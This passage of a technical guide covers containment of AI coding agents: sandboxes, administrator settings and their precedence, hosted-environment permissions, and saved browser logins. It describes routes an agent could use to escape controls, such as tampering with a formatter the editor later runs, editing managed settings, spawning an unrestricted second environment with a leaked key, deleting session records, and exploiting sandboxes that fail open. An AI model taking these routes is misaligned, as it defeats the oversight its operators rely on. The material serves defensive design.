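OpenAI concedes that harmful actions are still possible inside the sandbox, and gives the example of a code formatter installed in a project's folder. The agent is allowed to write to that folder, so it could add malicious code to the formatter. Many developers set their editor to run the formatter whenever they save a file. The editor runs outside the sandbox, so the next save would run the altered code with the developer's full permissions. The change might not appear in Git's list of modified files, because developers often configure Git to ignore installed packages.

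The formatter belongs in C, even though it isn't a configuration file and a list of settings would omit it. So do build scripts and any other workspace file that a program outside the sandbox will later run. Even the date function in the running example belongs in C, because the developer will eventually run the repaired program. An agent that writes code for people to use must be able to write files they will run, so C ∩ (W \ P) can't be empty.

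The developer can read the new date function before running it, but a change to an ignored package gets no such review, and the editor may run it seconds later. These unreviewed files are worth making read-only where possible, for example by installing packages before the agent starts and then blocking writes to the folder. The agent then has to ask whenever it needs a new package.

OpenAI's answer is defence in depth, in which the sandbox limits what commands can access and training helps the model use that access as the user intends. This is reasonable, but protecting such files then depends on the model's judgement, which a sandbox is supposed to make less important. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts. This addresses the problem more directly, because when the editor runs the altered formatter, the formatter has no more rights than the agent had.

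Lists of protected paths also go out of date. Claude Code's list covers the files of well over a dozen other tools, including package managers, build systems and editors. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic added several entries to the list in its documentation, including folders of plugin code that Claude Code reloads after every change, the stored copy of an organization's settings, and any settings file the user names when starting a session. Every new tool that takes instructions from a file in the repository adds another file that may need protecting, and that file stays unprotected until somebody notices it and adds it to the list.

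Rehberger's dot rule would help with tools that nobody has listed yet, but not with files such as `lefthook.yml` and `pyrightconfig.json`, which are on Anthropic's list. Listing the folders the agent may write to is more dependable. If only the folders for source code and tests are writable, a new tool's configuration file at the top of the repository is protected from the start. But builds often write their output elsewhere, so the developer will have to add folders until the ordinary commands work.

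These protections work only if the sandbox is running. GitLab, whose platform hosts code and runs agents on it, describes in its December 2026 guidance how a sandbox can fail to start. GitLab's sandbox protects its own settings folder, but if the machine lacks the rights to create the sandbox, the agent runs anyway and the log shows a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can choose to fail closed, which stops the job instead. Even then, GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container images, because those projects supply the sandbox program that GitLab looks for.

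### Containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes described so far restrict a command inside the developer's existing environment. The alternative is to give the agent a separate environment, such as a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes with its own file system and network connections, but it uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware.

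Separate environments protect secrets much better than sandboxing in place. A Codex command can read most of the developer's files by default, but a process in a container can read only what somebody has put there or shared with it. If the developer's cloud login stays outside, no command in the container can read it, even with network access. A flaw in the host's kernel may still let a process escape, whether it runs in a container or a sandbox in place. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine, where an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's own kernel still has to get through the layer that separates it from the host.

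The main drawback of containers and virtual machines is the work of setting them up. OpenAI argues for running the agent directly on the developer's machine because many developers have adapted their laptops over time, reproducing such an environment in a container takes work, and some workflows rely on tools that run on the host. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine from Microsoft, partly because Codex needs to work on the user's actual files and tools. Microsoft also doesn't offer Windows Sandbox on the Home edition of Windows.

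Sandboxing in place adds little delay by comparison. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, reported in October 2026 that its operating-system sandbox adds 50 milliseconds to each tool call on Linux, 110 on macOS and 164 on Windows. A session with 200 calls would therefore take 10 seconds longer on Linux and about 33 on Windows, which few people would notice next to the model's response time. These are one vendor's figures for its own product, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the comparison.

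Anthropic uses both approaches. According to Willison, Claude Code on a local machine runs commands under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, while Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, gets a full virtual machine. A plausible reason is that a programmer's agent needs the programmer's tools, which are harder to reproduce in a virtual machine than the simpler set-up of someone who wants a report written.

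The harness can also stay on the host while every command runs in a separate Linux environment, with access only to the folders and network hosts that the user allows. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes of this design, which work with Claude Code, Codex and one other agent. The harness can then keep its login and user-wide settings where no command can read them. But the commands can't use the developer's own compilers, and software that needs macOS or Windows tools won't build in the Linux environment.

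A virtual machine that shares the project folder with the host still exposes the developer to an altered formatter, because the agent can change the formatter inside the virtual machine and the developer's editor then runs it on the host. The virtual machine protects the developer's other files, but the isolation is complete only if the developer also edits and tests inside it, or copies back only source changes they have reviewed.

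For a developer who works alongside an agent on a familiar repository, sandboxing in place with the network off is probably the better choice, because people are more likely to keep using a protection that doesn't interfere with their tools. For an unfamiliar repository, or an agent that runs for hours without prompts, it is worth setting up a virtual machine with no personal credentials. In both cases, somebody must also decide who can loosen or turn off the limits. On its own machines, OpenAI uses an administrator's file that allows Codex to run only in its two sandboxed modes.

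## Settings that only an administrator can change

An administrator's file like OpenAI's works only if the harness gives it priority over other settings and the agent can't edit it. Either condition can hold without the other, because the harness's code determines which file takes priority, while the operating system's file permissions determine who can edit the administrator's file.

### Which setting takes priority

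When several levels set the same value, Claude Code normally uses the one from the highest level. In June 2026, Anthropic listed the levels, from highest to lowest, as managed settings, command-line options, the user's local settings for one project, the shared project settings, and the user's general settings. The shared project settings therefore override the user's general settings. This suits preferences a team should share but is risky for permissions, so Claude Code ignores some values in project files. For example, project files haven't been able to turn on auto mode since version 2.1.142, according to the *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a tool for writing settings files made by the security vendor PromptArmor.

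As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of file that an administrator can deploy for Codex, managed defaults and requirements. Managed defaults set the values that a session starts with. Users can change them during the session, but Codex restores them at the next start. Requirements limit the values that anyone can choose. If they allow only the two sandboxed modes and a developer tries to start Codex without a sandbox, Codex falls back to an allowed mode and tells the developer. A company that never wants Codex to run unsandboxed therefore needs a requirement.

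### Who can write to the file

Suppose the developer in the running example works for a company that moves the approvals list into a managed file. If the agent's account can write to that file, the agent can delete the line about packages there. This does more harm than the same edit to an ordinary settings file, which an administrator could override, because nothing overrides a managed file.

The location of a managed settings file usually prevents ordinary accounts from changing it. On Linux, Claude Code reads its managed file from `/etc/claude-code` and Codex reads its requirements from `/etc/codex`, and ordinary accounts can't normally write to either folder. Some managed settings are less well protected. As of June 2026, Codex on Windows read its managed defaults from a folder in the user's home directory, although its requirements were in a system-wide folder. Anthropic's documentation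 from November 2026 lists two places that users can write to. One is the current user's section of the Windows registry, which Claude Code reads only when no administrator has supplied a policy. The other is `/etc/claude-code` inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows.

Other settings can override even a well-protected file. In January 2026, OpenAI described administrator defaults for Codex as a baseline that other settings could override. An agent that couldn't edit those defaults could have overridden them by editing a settings file that took precedence.

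Several other files need the same protection as the managed file:

- Claude Code runs without a managed file if it doesn't find one, so the agent must be unable to delete or rename the file or the folder that contains it.
- An administrator can deploy the file as a link to another location. Claude Code still applies the policy if the link leads outside the system folder, but shows a warning, because the target may be easier to edit.
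- Codex's requirements can define hooks, but the administrator has to install the scripts that those hooks run. An agent that could edit the scripts could change what the policy does without touching the requirements.

All of these belong in C, the set of files that determine what the agent may do.

An organization can also keep the policy on a server. Claude Code stores a local copy, and an edit to that copy lasts only until the next successful download. Codex signs its local copy and downloads the policy again if the copy is corrupted.

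A managed setting restricts only the program that reads it, even if nobody can edit the setting. Anthropic points out that Claude Code's settings don't apply to a developer who calls Anthropic's API from another tool. An agent can also avoid them by starting another harness from the shell, unless a sandbox or network rule prevents it. A policy on a laptop doesn't automatically apply to work done elsewhere, either. Claude Code sessions in an Anthropic-hosted environment don't read the laptop's managed file, so their rules have to come from the server.

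### Combining lists

Priority is enough for settings with a single value, such as the sandbox mode. Lists are harder because a harness can combine them in several reasonable ways. Suppose the administrator allows the domains M = {a, b, c}, the project's file lists P = {b, c, d}, and there is a denylist D = {c}. If a denial beats a permission, the main possibilities are:

- Intersection gives (M ∩ P) \ D = {b}, so the agent can reach only what both lists contain.
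- The administrator's list alone gives M \ D = {a, b}.
- Union gives (M ∪ P) \ D = {a, b, d}, so the project has widened its own access.

Intersection comes closest to least privilege because it also removes domain `a`, which the administrator permits but the project doesn't need. But it requires every project to list each domain it uses, including those the administrator has already approved.

The union can allow many more domains than one. An agent that can edit the project's file can add any domain to P and then reach it, unless it is in D. The administrator wrote M as an allowlist, but only the denylist now limits the agent. To prevent this, the result must be a subset of M \ D whatever P contains. Intersecting the two lists guarantees this, and so does using the administrator's list alone.

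Claude Code, Codex and GitLab's Duo Agent Platform all have an option that makes the administrator's list of allowed domains the only one that applies. Without this option, projects or users can add domains. In Codex, the lists matter only when commands have network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that an administrator's network rules don't turn access on if the sandbox keeps it off.

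Other settings combine differently, as the table shows. The rules for Claude Code come from Anthropic and PromptArmor, and those for Codex come from OpenAI. The rules for GitLab come from its sandbox documentation and its *Agent tool governance*, which covers a feature that was in beta in June 2026.

| Setting | How the levels combine | Can a lower level add access? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: allowed domains | Union, or the administrator's list alone | Yes, unless the administrator locks the list |
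| Claude Code: writable paths in the sandbox | Union | Yes |
| Claude Code: tool servers, with a locked managed list | Intersection of the user's servers and the administrator's list | No |
| Codex: allowed domains | The administrator can make the managed list exclusive | Yes, unless exclusive |
| Codex: sandbox and approval modes | The user's choice must be one the administrator allows | No |
| Codex: rules for commands | The strictest rule wins | No |
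| GitLab: allowed domains | Union, or the administrator's list alone | Only if the administrator permits it |
| GitLab: approval rules for tools | A project's rule must be at least as strict as the group's | No |

The row on writable paths matters most for an agent's access to its own environment. As of mid-2026, PromptArmor's list of Claude Code settings included locks for allowed domains and readable paths but none for writable paths. A project's settings file could therefore make another folder writable inside the sandbox, and to prevent this, an administrator had to deny writes to particular paths. The operating system's permissions still apply, so the project can't give the agent write access to a file that the developer's account can't change.

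Denylists usually combine by union, which is safe because an extra denial can only reduce access. Claude Code's lock on permission rules is an exception because it makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects, including denials. If c were a command instead of a domain, and the developer had denied it, this lock would cancel the denial and the allowed set would be {a, b, c}. Anthropic tells administrators to copy any denials they rely on into the managed settings. The lock on domains doesn't have this problem, because Claude Code still applies denied domains from every level.

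Locks can also stop legitimate work. Cowork, which runs on Claude Code, adds allow rules at the start of each session to give it access to its working folders. The lock on permission rules discards these allow rules. In a session that requires approval for edits, Cowork then can't show the prompt for a write to the working folders, so the write fails until the administrator adds rules for those folders.

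Asking the user to approve an unfamiliar domain is a compromise between allowing it and blocking it. OpenAI does this on its own machines, where it also allows expected destinations and blocks unwanted ones. A project can then get access to a new domain, but the agent can't grant that access alone.

### GitLab's baseline and project file

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, which runs agents in automated jobs, combines a list controlled by an administrator with a file that the agent may be able to edit. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, as of late November 2026, the owner of a top-level group sets a baseline of allowed and denied domains for every project in the group, and a checkbox determines whether projects may extend it.

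With the box ticked, GitLab adds the project's allowed domains to the owner's. The project can also turn on two options that the owner has left off. One gives the flow access to all Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. The other adds more than a hundred recommended domains, mostly package registries and other development services. GitLab warns that data could leave through these domains, and that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist can use that service's own connections to reach further.

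When the box is unticked, GitLab ignores the domains the project allows but still blocks the ones it denies. The project can turn the two options off but not on. In the example, the first mode gives {a, b, d} and the second gives {a, b}, assuming that a denial overrides an allowance here too.

The project's additions are in `agent-config.yml`. According to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*, GitLab reads this file only from the project's default branch, the main version of the code. An agent can edit the file on another branch, but the edit has no effect until it reaches the default branch. If someone other than the agent has to merge it, that person gives the consent that the condition on A(t) requires.

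That protection disappears if the agent can push directly to the default branch. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* therefore recommends protecting the branch and requiring particular reviewers to approve changes to this file. Reviewers also have to catch problems in those changes. GitLab's tracker entry *dap_agent_config_candidate* mentions an earlier change to the file in GitLab's main project that GitLab had to undo because it broke flows in production after it was merged. The entry introduces a second, inactive copy of the file, which lets GitLab merge a change and switch it on separately.

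The file can also contain a set-up script, which runs commands before the flow starts, for instance to install packages. The script runs before the sandbox applies, so the sandbox's file and network rules don't cover it. The script can also read the access tokens of the user who triggered the flow. Anyone who can change the file can therefore run commands with another person's credentials. Hardy's compiler similarly used one party's authority to carry out another's instructions.

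Unticking the box stops the project from adding d to the flow's allowlist, but the project's set-up script can still contact d if the runner can reach it. The script is still a sensible place to install the missing package from the running example. The agent can propose a line that installs it, and a reviewer can approve that line before it runs, so the agent doesn't need to be free to install packages during the flow.

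### Failing open and failing closed

By default, if GitLab can't start its sandbox, it runs the flow without one. This happens when the job's container image (the packaged file system in which the job runs) lacks Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, or when the job can't create the isolated views of users and files that the runtime uses.

The owner's domain lists then have no effect. In the example, the agent can reach c, d and anything else the runner can reach, whether or not the owner ticked the box. The flow may still finish normally, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the warning in the log.

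If the owner chooses to fail closed instead, a project can't turn this requirement off, but a missing component on the runners then stops the work. An organization can reduce this risk by fixing the jobs that show the warning before it turns the requirement on.

Even then, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for a project with a set-up script because, as with a custom image, the project controls which program GitLab's check finds. This is true even if the project uses GitLab's default image, which GitLab says runs with root privileges. GitLab also offers a hardened image that runs as an ordinary user, so a set-up script can't install system packages there.

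For jobs that might run without a sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting network traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host. Such a firewall is more dependable because neither it nor its rules come from the project, and it stays in place if the sandbox doesn't start.

Makers also have to choose to fail closed separately for each part of a policy. Claude Code refuses to start if its managed file contains invalid JSON. But if the operating system blocks Claude Code from reading the file, and there is no other administrator policy, sessions start without the policy. If the managed list of denied domains contains an invalid entry, Claude Code withholds the managed list of allowed domains too, because otherwise the permissions would apply without the restrictions that came with them.

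One setting stops Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. If the setting's value is invalid, Claude Code ignores the value so that one unreadable entry can't stop sessions across a whole company. PromptArmor lists the setting as off by default. When it is off and the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed.

If Codex can't download its requirements from OpenAI's servers and has no valid local copy, it continues without them. Administrators can reduce this risk by also putting the most important requirements in the system file, which Codex uses for anything the server's requirements leave unset. Claude Code has an option to exit if it can't download a fresh policy.

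A system can also deny access when an error occurs but allow it when a rule is missing. GitLab's beta feature for approving tool calls gives the agent no tools if a persistent error prevents the feature from determining the rules. But in June 2026, its documentation was inconsistent about tools with no rule. The table of defaults listed approval as required for tools that write or delete, but according to a later sentence, tools without a rule run without approval. Setting an explicit rule for each tool is safer until GitLab clears this up.

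### When the developer is also the administrator

Many developers are administrators of their own machines, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a developer can edit the managed settings file. An agent with the developer's full rights can make the same edit. A company can use device-management software to restore the file on a schedule, but the altered version applies until the next restore.

An administrator's programs don't always have administrator rights. On Windows, when User Account Control is on, programs started normally usually run with standard rights, even if the user is an administrator. Windows shows an elevation prompt when a program needs more rights. Claude Code's managed settings file is in the Program Files folder, so an agent without elevated rights can't normally change it. On macOS and Linux, users can run a command with elevated rights through `sudo`, which usually requires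 a password.

Approving an elevation prompt is a fairly weak form of consent, because the prompt identifies the program requesting more rights but doesn't list the changes the program will make. A developer who expects to install a package may approve an installer that also changes the managed file. Prompts help even less if `sudo` doesn't require a password, or if the developer starts the harness with administrator rights, since the commands it runs normally inherit them. Elevation prompts don't protect files in the developer's home folder or repository, because changing those takes no special rights.

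Running the agent under its own standard account protects more. The agent then can't write to system folders or to the developer's home folder unless somebody grants it access, which also protects the developer's personal settings and start-up scripts. On Windows, elevation from a standard account usually requires an administrator's password, so an absent-minded click isn't enough to approve it.

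Codex's Windows sandbox runs only the agent's commands under the new account, as Wiesen describes, so the commands can't rewrite the harness's settings in the developer's home folder. If the whole harness runs under that account, its user-level settings move there too, and the agent can edit them again. In that case, the important restrictions should be in a managed file that the new account can't write to.

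Under the separate account, the agent no longer has the developer's logins or the tools installed in the developer's home folder, so somebody has to provide any it needs. It also needs write access to the repository to do its work, so project settings there still need protected paths.

A developer who works alone can use these protections without a company's device-management software by creating the managed file with administrator rights and then running the agent without those rights. This takes little effort and is probably enough for supervised work. For an agent that runs unattended, a separate account is worth the extra set-up, particularly if the developer's own account holds logins the agent doesn't need.

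## Rights to create, change and delete hosted environments

On a laptop, file permissions protect an administrator's settings. A hosted environment also has settings outside its disk, in the definition the provider uses to build it. The definition lists the packages to install, the files to load and the network hosts to allow. An agent inside the environment can't edit the definition like a file, but it can change it through the provider's interface if it has a credential that permits this. Protecting the definition therefore depends on who holds such credentials.

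### From definition to deletion

Anthropic and Google both host environments for agents, but they define "environment" differently. In Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, from November 2026, an environment is a reusable definition. Each session, or run of an agent, gets a fresh Linux container built from it, and sessions that use the same definition don't share files. In Google's *Environments in managed agents*, from October 2026, an environment is a Linux system together with its files. A developer who passes its ID with the next request gets the same files and installed packages back.

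Google creates an environment when a request calls for a new one. After 15 minutes without activity, it takes a snapshot and stops the environment. It keeps the snapshot for seven days after the last use, so the developer can resume work, and then deletes it. An environment in daily use therefore never expires. An Anthropic environment definition lasts until someone archives or deletes it. Archiving makes it read-only and prevents new sessions from using it. In June 2026, Anthropic let existing sessions continue after archiving, and allowed deletion only if no session referred to the definition.

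The two services also handle updates differently. On Google's, a developer can send new network rules with a request to an existing environment. The new rules replace all the old ones, and the files stay unchanged. On Anthropic's, an update applies only to new containers, and existing sessions keep their original configuration, according to *Managed Agents*, a June 2026 copy of an instruction file for coding agents. If that still holds, narrowing an allowlist after an incident does not restrict sessions that are already running, so somebody has to stop them.

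### Control plane and data plane

The control plane is the set of interfaces that create, configure and delete resources, and the data plane is the set that use resources already configured. Running a test suite in a container uses the data plane, whereas widening the container's allowlist uses the control plane. An agent needs the data plane constantly but hardly ever needs the control plane, so a team can usually keep control-plane credentials away from it.

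Products don't always draw this line in the same place. Claude Platform on AWS offers Anthropic's services through an Amazon Web Services account. Anthropic's *IAM actions for Claude Platform on AWS*, from November 2026, explains how the AWS audit log classifies each action. Changes to stored secrets count as management events, which are logged by default. Creating, changing and deleting environments are control-plane operations by the definition above, but the log classifies them as data events, along with ordinary model requests. A team that wants to know who widened an allowlist should check that it is logging data events too.

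Google's examples use a single API key to start work in an environment, replace its network rules and delete it. A team can still separate these rights by putting its own small service in front of Google's API. The service would hold the key and accept only the text of a task and the name of an approved environment.

### Getting out through a second environment

Suppose the agent in the running example works in a hosted environment whose allowlist permits access only to the company's code host and the provider's API. The missing package is on a public registry, so the agent can't download it. But somebody has left an API key in the container so that the tests can call a model, and this key can also define environments and start sessions. Without changing the first environment's allowlist, the agent could define a second environment with unrestricted network access and start a session there.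 It could then give that session the task and any file it can read.

Keys with such broad rights are easy to create. Sonrai Security's *3 Prerequisites to Adopting Claude Platform on AWS* reports that long-term keys made in the AWS console last a year by default. They permit nearly every action in all of the customer's API workspaces. (An API workspace is Anthropic's grouping of a team's environments, sessions and other resources, and has nothing to do with the agent's workspace.)

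The condition on A(t) doesn't rule this out, because A(t) is a set of effects. If an agent has the right to define any environment, A(0) already contains everything it could do through one, so the set doesn't grow when the agent uses that right.

The rule of attenuation does prevent it. Let N(E) be the set of hosts that environment E can reach. If an agent in E creates E′, then N(E′) ⊆ N(E) must hold. A platform could enforce this by setting N(E′) = R ∩ N(E), where R is the set of requested hosts. If E can reach the code host but not the registry, an agent that requested both would get only the code host. The same rule should cover files and credentials.

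When an agent creates environments, the platform has to divide the agent's remaining time and money among them. If the platform only checked each environment separately, an agent with a ten-hour limit could create ten environments that each run for ten hours, using a hundred hours in total.

Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building agents, applies attenuation to people who assign roles, who can grant only permissions within their own role, according to its *Permissions reference* as of October 2026. On Claude Platform on AWS, rights apply to an action in an API workspace, so anyone with the right to create environments can create unrestricted ones. Until platforms check new environments against their creators' own limits, it is safer not to give the agent the right to create them.

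In Anthropic's self-hosted arrangement, the model runs at Anthropic, while a program called a worker runs the tool calls on the customer's machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, from November 2026, tells developers to keep the API key that creates sessions off the worker's machine, because the agent's tool calls could read it. The worker instead gets a narrower credential, an environment key that works only for one environment's queue of tasks. Anthropic's *Security model* also describes a separate secret for each session, which should enter only the sandbox serving that session.

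### Creating an environment

A team needs new environments for ordinary reasons, such as a project that uses a different compiler. Someone who misuses the right to create them can set up an unrestricted environment, as in the example, or one that installs a malicious package before the agent starts.

The narrowest workable grant lets developers and agents propose environment definitions, and lets a deployment job create the environments after a person has reviewed the definitions. Anthropic's command-line tool can create an environment from a file, so the team can keep definitions in a repository and review them like code. The deployment job needs the right to create environments in one API workspace. It should read definitions only from a protected branch, because otherwise an agent that can push code can also define environments.

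### Updating an environment or session

Definitions need updates when a dependency moves to a new host or a package needs a security fix. A harmful update can do more damage than a harmful new environment, because it affects every later session that uses the definition, including other people's. Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of definitions and recommends that teams keep their own record of frequent changes. If only the deployment job's credential can update definitions, the repository's history provides that record.

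Sessions have their own settings, and Anthropic's *Session operations*, from November 2026, says a developer can replace an idle session's tools and their permission rules. On AWS, the right to send messages to a session also allows these changes, so a program that only needs to relay messages can also loosen the agent's permissions. The ready-made policy for self-hosted workers includes this right, though it doesn't let a worker define environments or start sessions. An administrator can't split the right, but can limit it to one API workspace and keep the worker's credential where the agent's commands can't read it.

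### Deleting an environment or session

Teams delete environments to free resources or remove a customer's data. On Anthropic's service, an environment is a definition that holds no work, but deleting a session permanently removes its event history, its container and any files it produced. On Google's service, the environment holds the files, so deleting the environment deletes them.

Deletion also destroys evidence. If an agent damages a database and then deletes the session, either to tidy up or because it followed planted instructions, the developer loses the unfinished repair and the record of what went wrong. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone to delete a running session, but a caller who can send messages to the session can interrupt it first. Google's automatic deletion can also remove evidence, since an investigator has only seven days after the last use to copy the files.

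Few people need to delete anything by hand. A clean-up job can copy each session's events and output files elsewhere and delete the session after a fixed period. The job's code has to enforce that period, because on AWS the right to delete sessions covers every session in the API workspace, however recent.

Other staff can archive sessions instead, which stops new activity but preserves the history. Archiving a definition is riskier, so only the administrator should be able to do it. *Managed Agents* describes it as irreversible, and *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of personal notes on Anthropic's documentation, says that scheduled work using an archived definition fails and pauses.

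### Starting a session

A scheduler needs to start sessions, for example to repair failing tests every night. Someone who steals its credential can run up costs. They can also choose which definition to use, because AWS grants apply to a whole API workspace. If the workspace contains both a restricted and an unrestricted definition, the scheduler can start either. Anthropic also allows a caller to override the agent's system prompt and skills when creating a session.

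The scheduler should therefore have an API workspace containing only the definitions it may use. The scheduler needs the rights to create sessions and read their status. It doesn't need the broader right to update sessions, because a session can receive its first instruction at creation.

None of the ready-made AWS policies fits this role. The policy for model requests doesn't allow starting sessions, and the next broader one includes every action on agents, sessions and environments. But AWS's *IAM policies* explains that administrators can grant specific actions in specific API workspaces, so they can write a custom policy.

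### The network allowlist

The network allowlist is one security setting that belongs in the environment's definition. If the provider enforces it outside the container, the agent can't loosen it by editing a file. Anthropic warns that "Model behavior is not a security control", because an agent may, for instance, try another approach after a website blocks its request.

Codex also runs in the cloud, where each environment has its own internet setting. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, as of May 2026 Codex gave set-up scripts full internet access, then turned it off by default before the agent started. The set-up script could therefore install the running example's missing package, and the agent would not need to reach the registry. As with GitLab's set-up scripts, whoever can edit the script decides what runs with full internet access.

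If the agent needs the internet, the team can allow only certain domains. One preset allows about 70 domains that developers commonly use for dependencies, including github.com and google.com. A team that needs only one registry is better off starting with the empty list and adding that registry.

The team can also restrict requests to three HTTP methods that normally only read data. This would block the data leak in OpenAI's example of prompt injection, because the leak uses a method for sending data. The protection is incomplete because, as Anthropic points out, just fetching an address can change data on some websites.

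Default network access varies even within one company. In October 2026, Google's managed agents had unrestricted outbound access by default. In May, Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* described a closely related service with network access off by default. Anthropic's default was unrestricted in June, but by November the company recommended a restricted network unless the agent had to reach sites that nobody could list in advance.

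An allowlist can also permit more than its name suggests:

- Many of Google's examples end with an entry that matches every domain. The list then attaches credentials to requests for certain hosts but blocks nothing.
- Anthropic's option for package managers also opens code hosts such as GitHub and Bitbucket. Anthropic maintains this list and can change it, so an environment's access can grow without anyone editing the definition.
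- In June, Anthropic's allowlist didn't cover the agent's web search and page-fetching tools, which run on Anthropic's servers. By November it did.

Google can keep a secret out of the environment by adding it to requests after they leave. The agent can't read or copy the secret, but it can use it with every host the rule covers. In Google's instructions for private storage, the Python example adds the token to requests for all hosts under googleapis.com, while the JavaScript example names only the storage host. The JavaScript version is safer because a token with broad rights could otherwise give the agent access to other Google services, possibly including control-plane services.

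### Roles for one team

Suppose a team uses Claude Platform on AWS to repair failing tests every night. It could divide the rights as follows:

| Role | Environment definitions | Sessions | Inside the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator, through the deployment job | Creates, updates and archives them | No rights | No access |
| Scheduler | No rights | Starts them and reads their status | No access |
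| Clean-up job | No rights | Copies their records and deletes old ones | No access |
| Agent | No rights | No rights | Edits files and runs commands |

Planted text in a bug report might tell the agent to get wider network access, but the agent has no credential for defining another environment. It also can't delete the record of its session. Someone who steals the scheduler's credential can waste money and give agents bad instructions, but can't loosen the network rules.

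The division doesn't protect against a mistake in an approved definition, which affects every session that uses that definition. The division also doesn't stop an agent from sending data to a host on the allowlist or deleting source files in its own container.

The scheduler can also become a confused deputy. If it reads its job list from a file the agent can edit, the agent can control what the scheduler starts, even though the table gives the agent no such right. The job list should therefore be stored where the agent can't write, or changes to it should go through the same review as changes to the definitions.

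In a small team, one person may fill every human role. Separate credentials are still worthwhile because the agent can use only those it can reach, but they don't provide a second opinion on a bad definition. A larger team can require another person to approve the definition. Kore.ai, for example, has separate permissions for creating and approving a version of an agent.

### Disposable and persistent environments

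A disposable environment exists for one task, while a persistent one carries its files into the next. If an agent damages a code formatter in an Anthropic cloud container, the next session gets a fresh container without the damage. In a Google environment, the damaged formatter is still there when the developer resumes work. Google Cloud also allows several agents to share an environment, so a different agent may be the next to run the damaged formatter.

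The risk increases with the number of tasks between rebuilds. At the earlier illustrative rate of one unnoticed harmful change per thousand independent tasks, the 250th task in an environment that the team never rebuilds has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999²⁴⁹) of starting with such a change present. If the team rebuilds the environment after every fifth task, the chance never exceeds about 0.4%. If each task gets a new environment, the chance is zero for changes stored in the environment itself.

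Deleting a hosted environment may not remove changes stored outside it. For example, an agent may have pushed a commit or written to a memory store, and Anthropic keeps memory stores when someone deletes a session. Saved browser logins can also outlast an environment.

With self-hosted sandboxes, the customer decides whether environments are disposable. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* describes a template that gives each session its own sandbox and shuts it down when the session ends. E2B, another sandbox provider, offers a template that sends sessions to a persistent worker sandbox. Both templates work with Anthropic's Managed Agents, so a team can't assume that files will or won't carry over just because it uses that service. Even disposable environments depend on clean-up, and Anthropic warns that a worker can leave copies of memory files behind if it exits without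 its normal shutdown.

Google says that creating a fresh environment takes up to about five seconds, and longer with a large repository. Reinstalling packages adds to this, but they can come from the reviewed definition instead of an earlier agent's disk. A bigger drawback of starting afresh is that somebody has to save any unfinished work before the old environment disappears.

For scheduled jobs such as the nightly repairs, a few seconds hardly matter, so disposable environments are the better default. A persistent environment makes more sense for a task that lasts several days and builds up data that would be slow to recreate. It is best to use it for only one project and one agent, and to copy out the results and logs before deleting it when the project ends.

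## Saved browser state: cookies, logins and profiles

A fresh environment comes with a browser that isn't logged in anywhere. Suppose the agent that repairs failing tests every night also has to read bug reports on the company's issue tracker, which requires a login. The team could store the tracker's password where the agent can use it. Or a person could log in once and save a browser profile, which is data such as cookies and local storage that later sessions can load. The agent's sessions would then start logged in.

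### Why a cookie can replace a password

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, and the browser sends it back with later requests to that site. The browser also has local storage, which the site's scripts can read and write.

When someone logs in, the website checks the password, and perhaps a code from a phone, and then issues a secret for that session. According to NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, this secret keeps the session going and is usually stored in a cookie. The site doesn't ask for the password again. A secret that works for whoever presents it is a bearer token. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that a stolen login cookie bypasses two-factor authentication because the theft happens after the login.

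A browser profile relies on the same property for a legitimate purpose. It is more sensitive than a password because it also carries the result of the second authentication check, but less sensitive in that the login eventually expires. NIST advises against keeping bearer secrets after the browser restarts, which is what a profile is designed to do. A team that uses profiles is therefore making an exception to that advice and should limit who can access the profiles.

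A profile can also give access to more accounts than the person who set it up intended. Many companies use single sign-on, where one identity provider confirms the user's identity to many sites. The provider keeps its own session, separate from each site's, so it can sign the user in to another site without a new login. If the person logs in to the tracker this way and the profile includes the provider's cookie, the agent may also be able to open the payroll site.

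The contents of a saved browser profile vary by product. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, includes a hosted browser whose profiles hold cookies and local storage. Elsewhere, AWS also lists session storage and browsing history. H Company, which sells agents that operate browsers, builds a profile from Chrome's data folder. That folder can also contain saved passwords and extensions, so loading it can bring in programs as well as logins. H Company warns customers not to upload their everyday Chrome folder and tells them to make a clean one for the agent.

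### Amazon's profiles, step by step

AWS added profiles to AgentCore on 6 February 2026. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes four steps:

1. An administrator creates an empty profile.
2. Someone starts a browser session and logs in to the website.
3. While that session is still running, someone asks AWS to save its state to the profile.
4. A later session names the profile when it starts, and AWS loads the saved state into it.

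AWS reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) that profiles cut session setup time from minutes to tens of seconds for customers who run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day.

AWS saves browser state to a profile only on request. Each save overwrites the profile's earlier data, so saving from the wrong session can destroy a working login. Several sessions can load one profile at the same time, but changes made in one don't appear in the others. A new save affects only sessions that start later, so a team that replaces a harmful profile also has to stop any running sessions still using the old one.

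AWS tells customers to restrict access to profiles because they may contain login cookies, but its sample policy is a poor starting point. One statement grants permission to start sessions and save them to profiles, and it covers every profile in the account. A team that copies this statement into its agent's role lets the agent load or overwrite any saved login.

### Separating loading from saving

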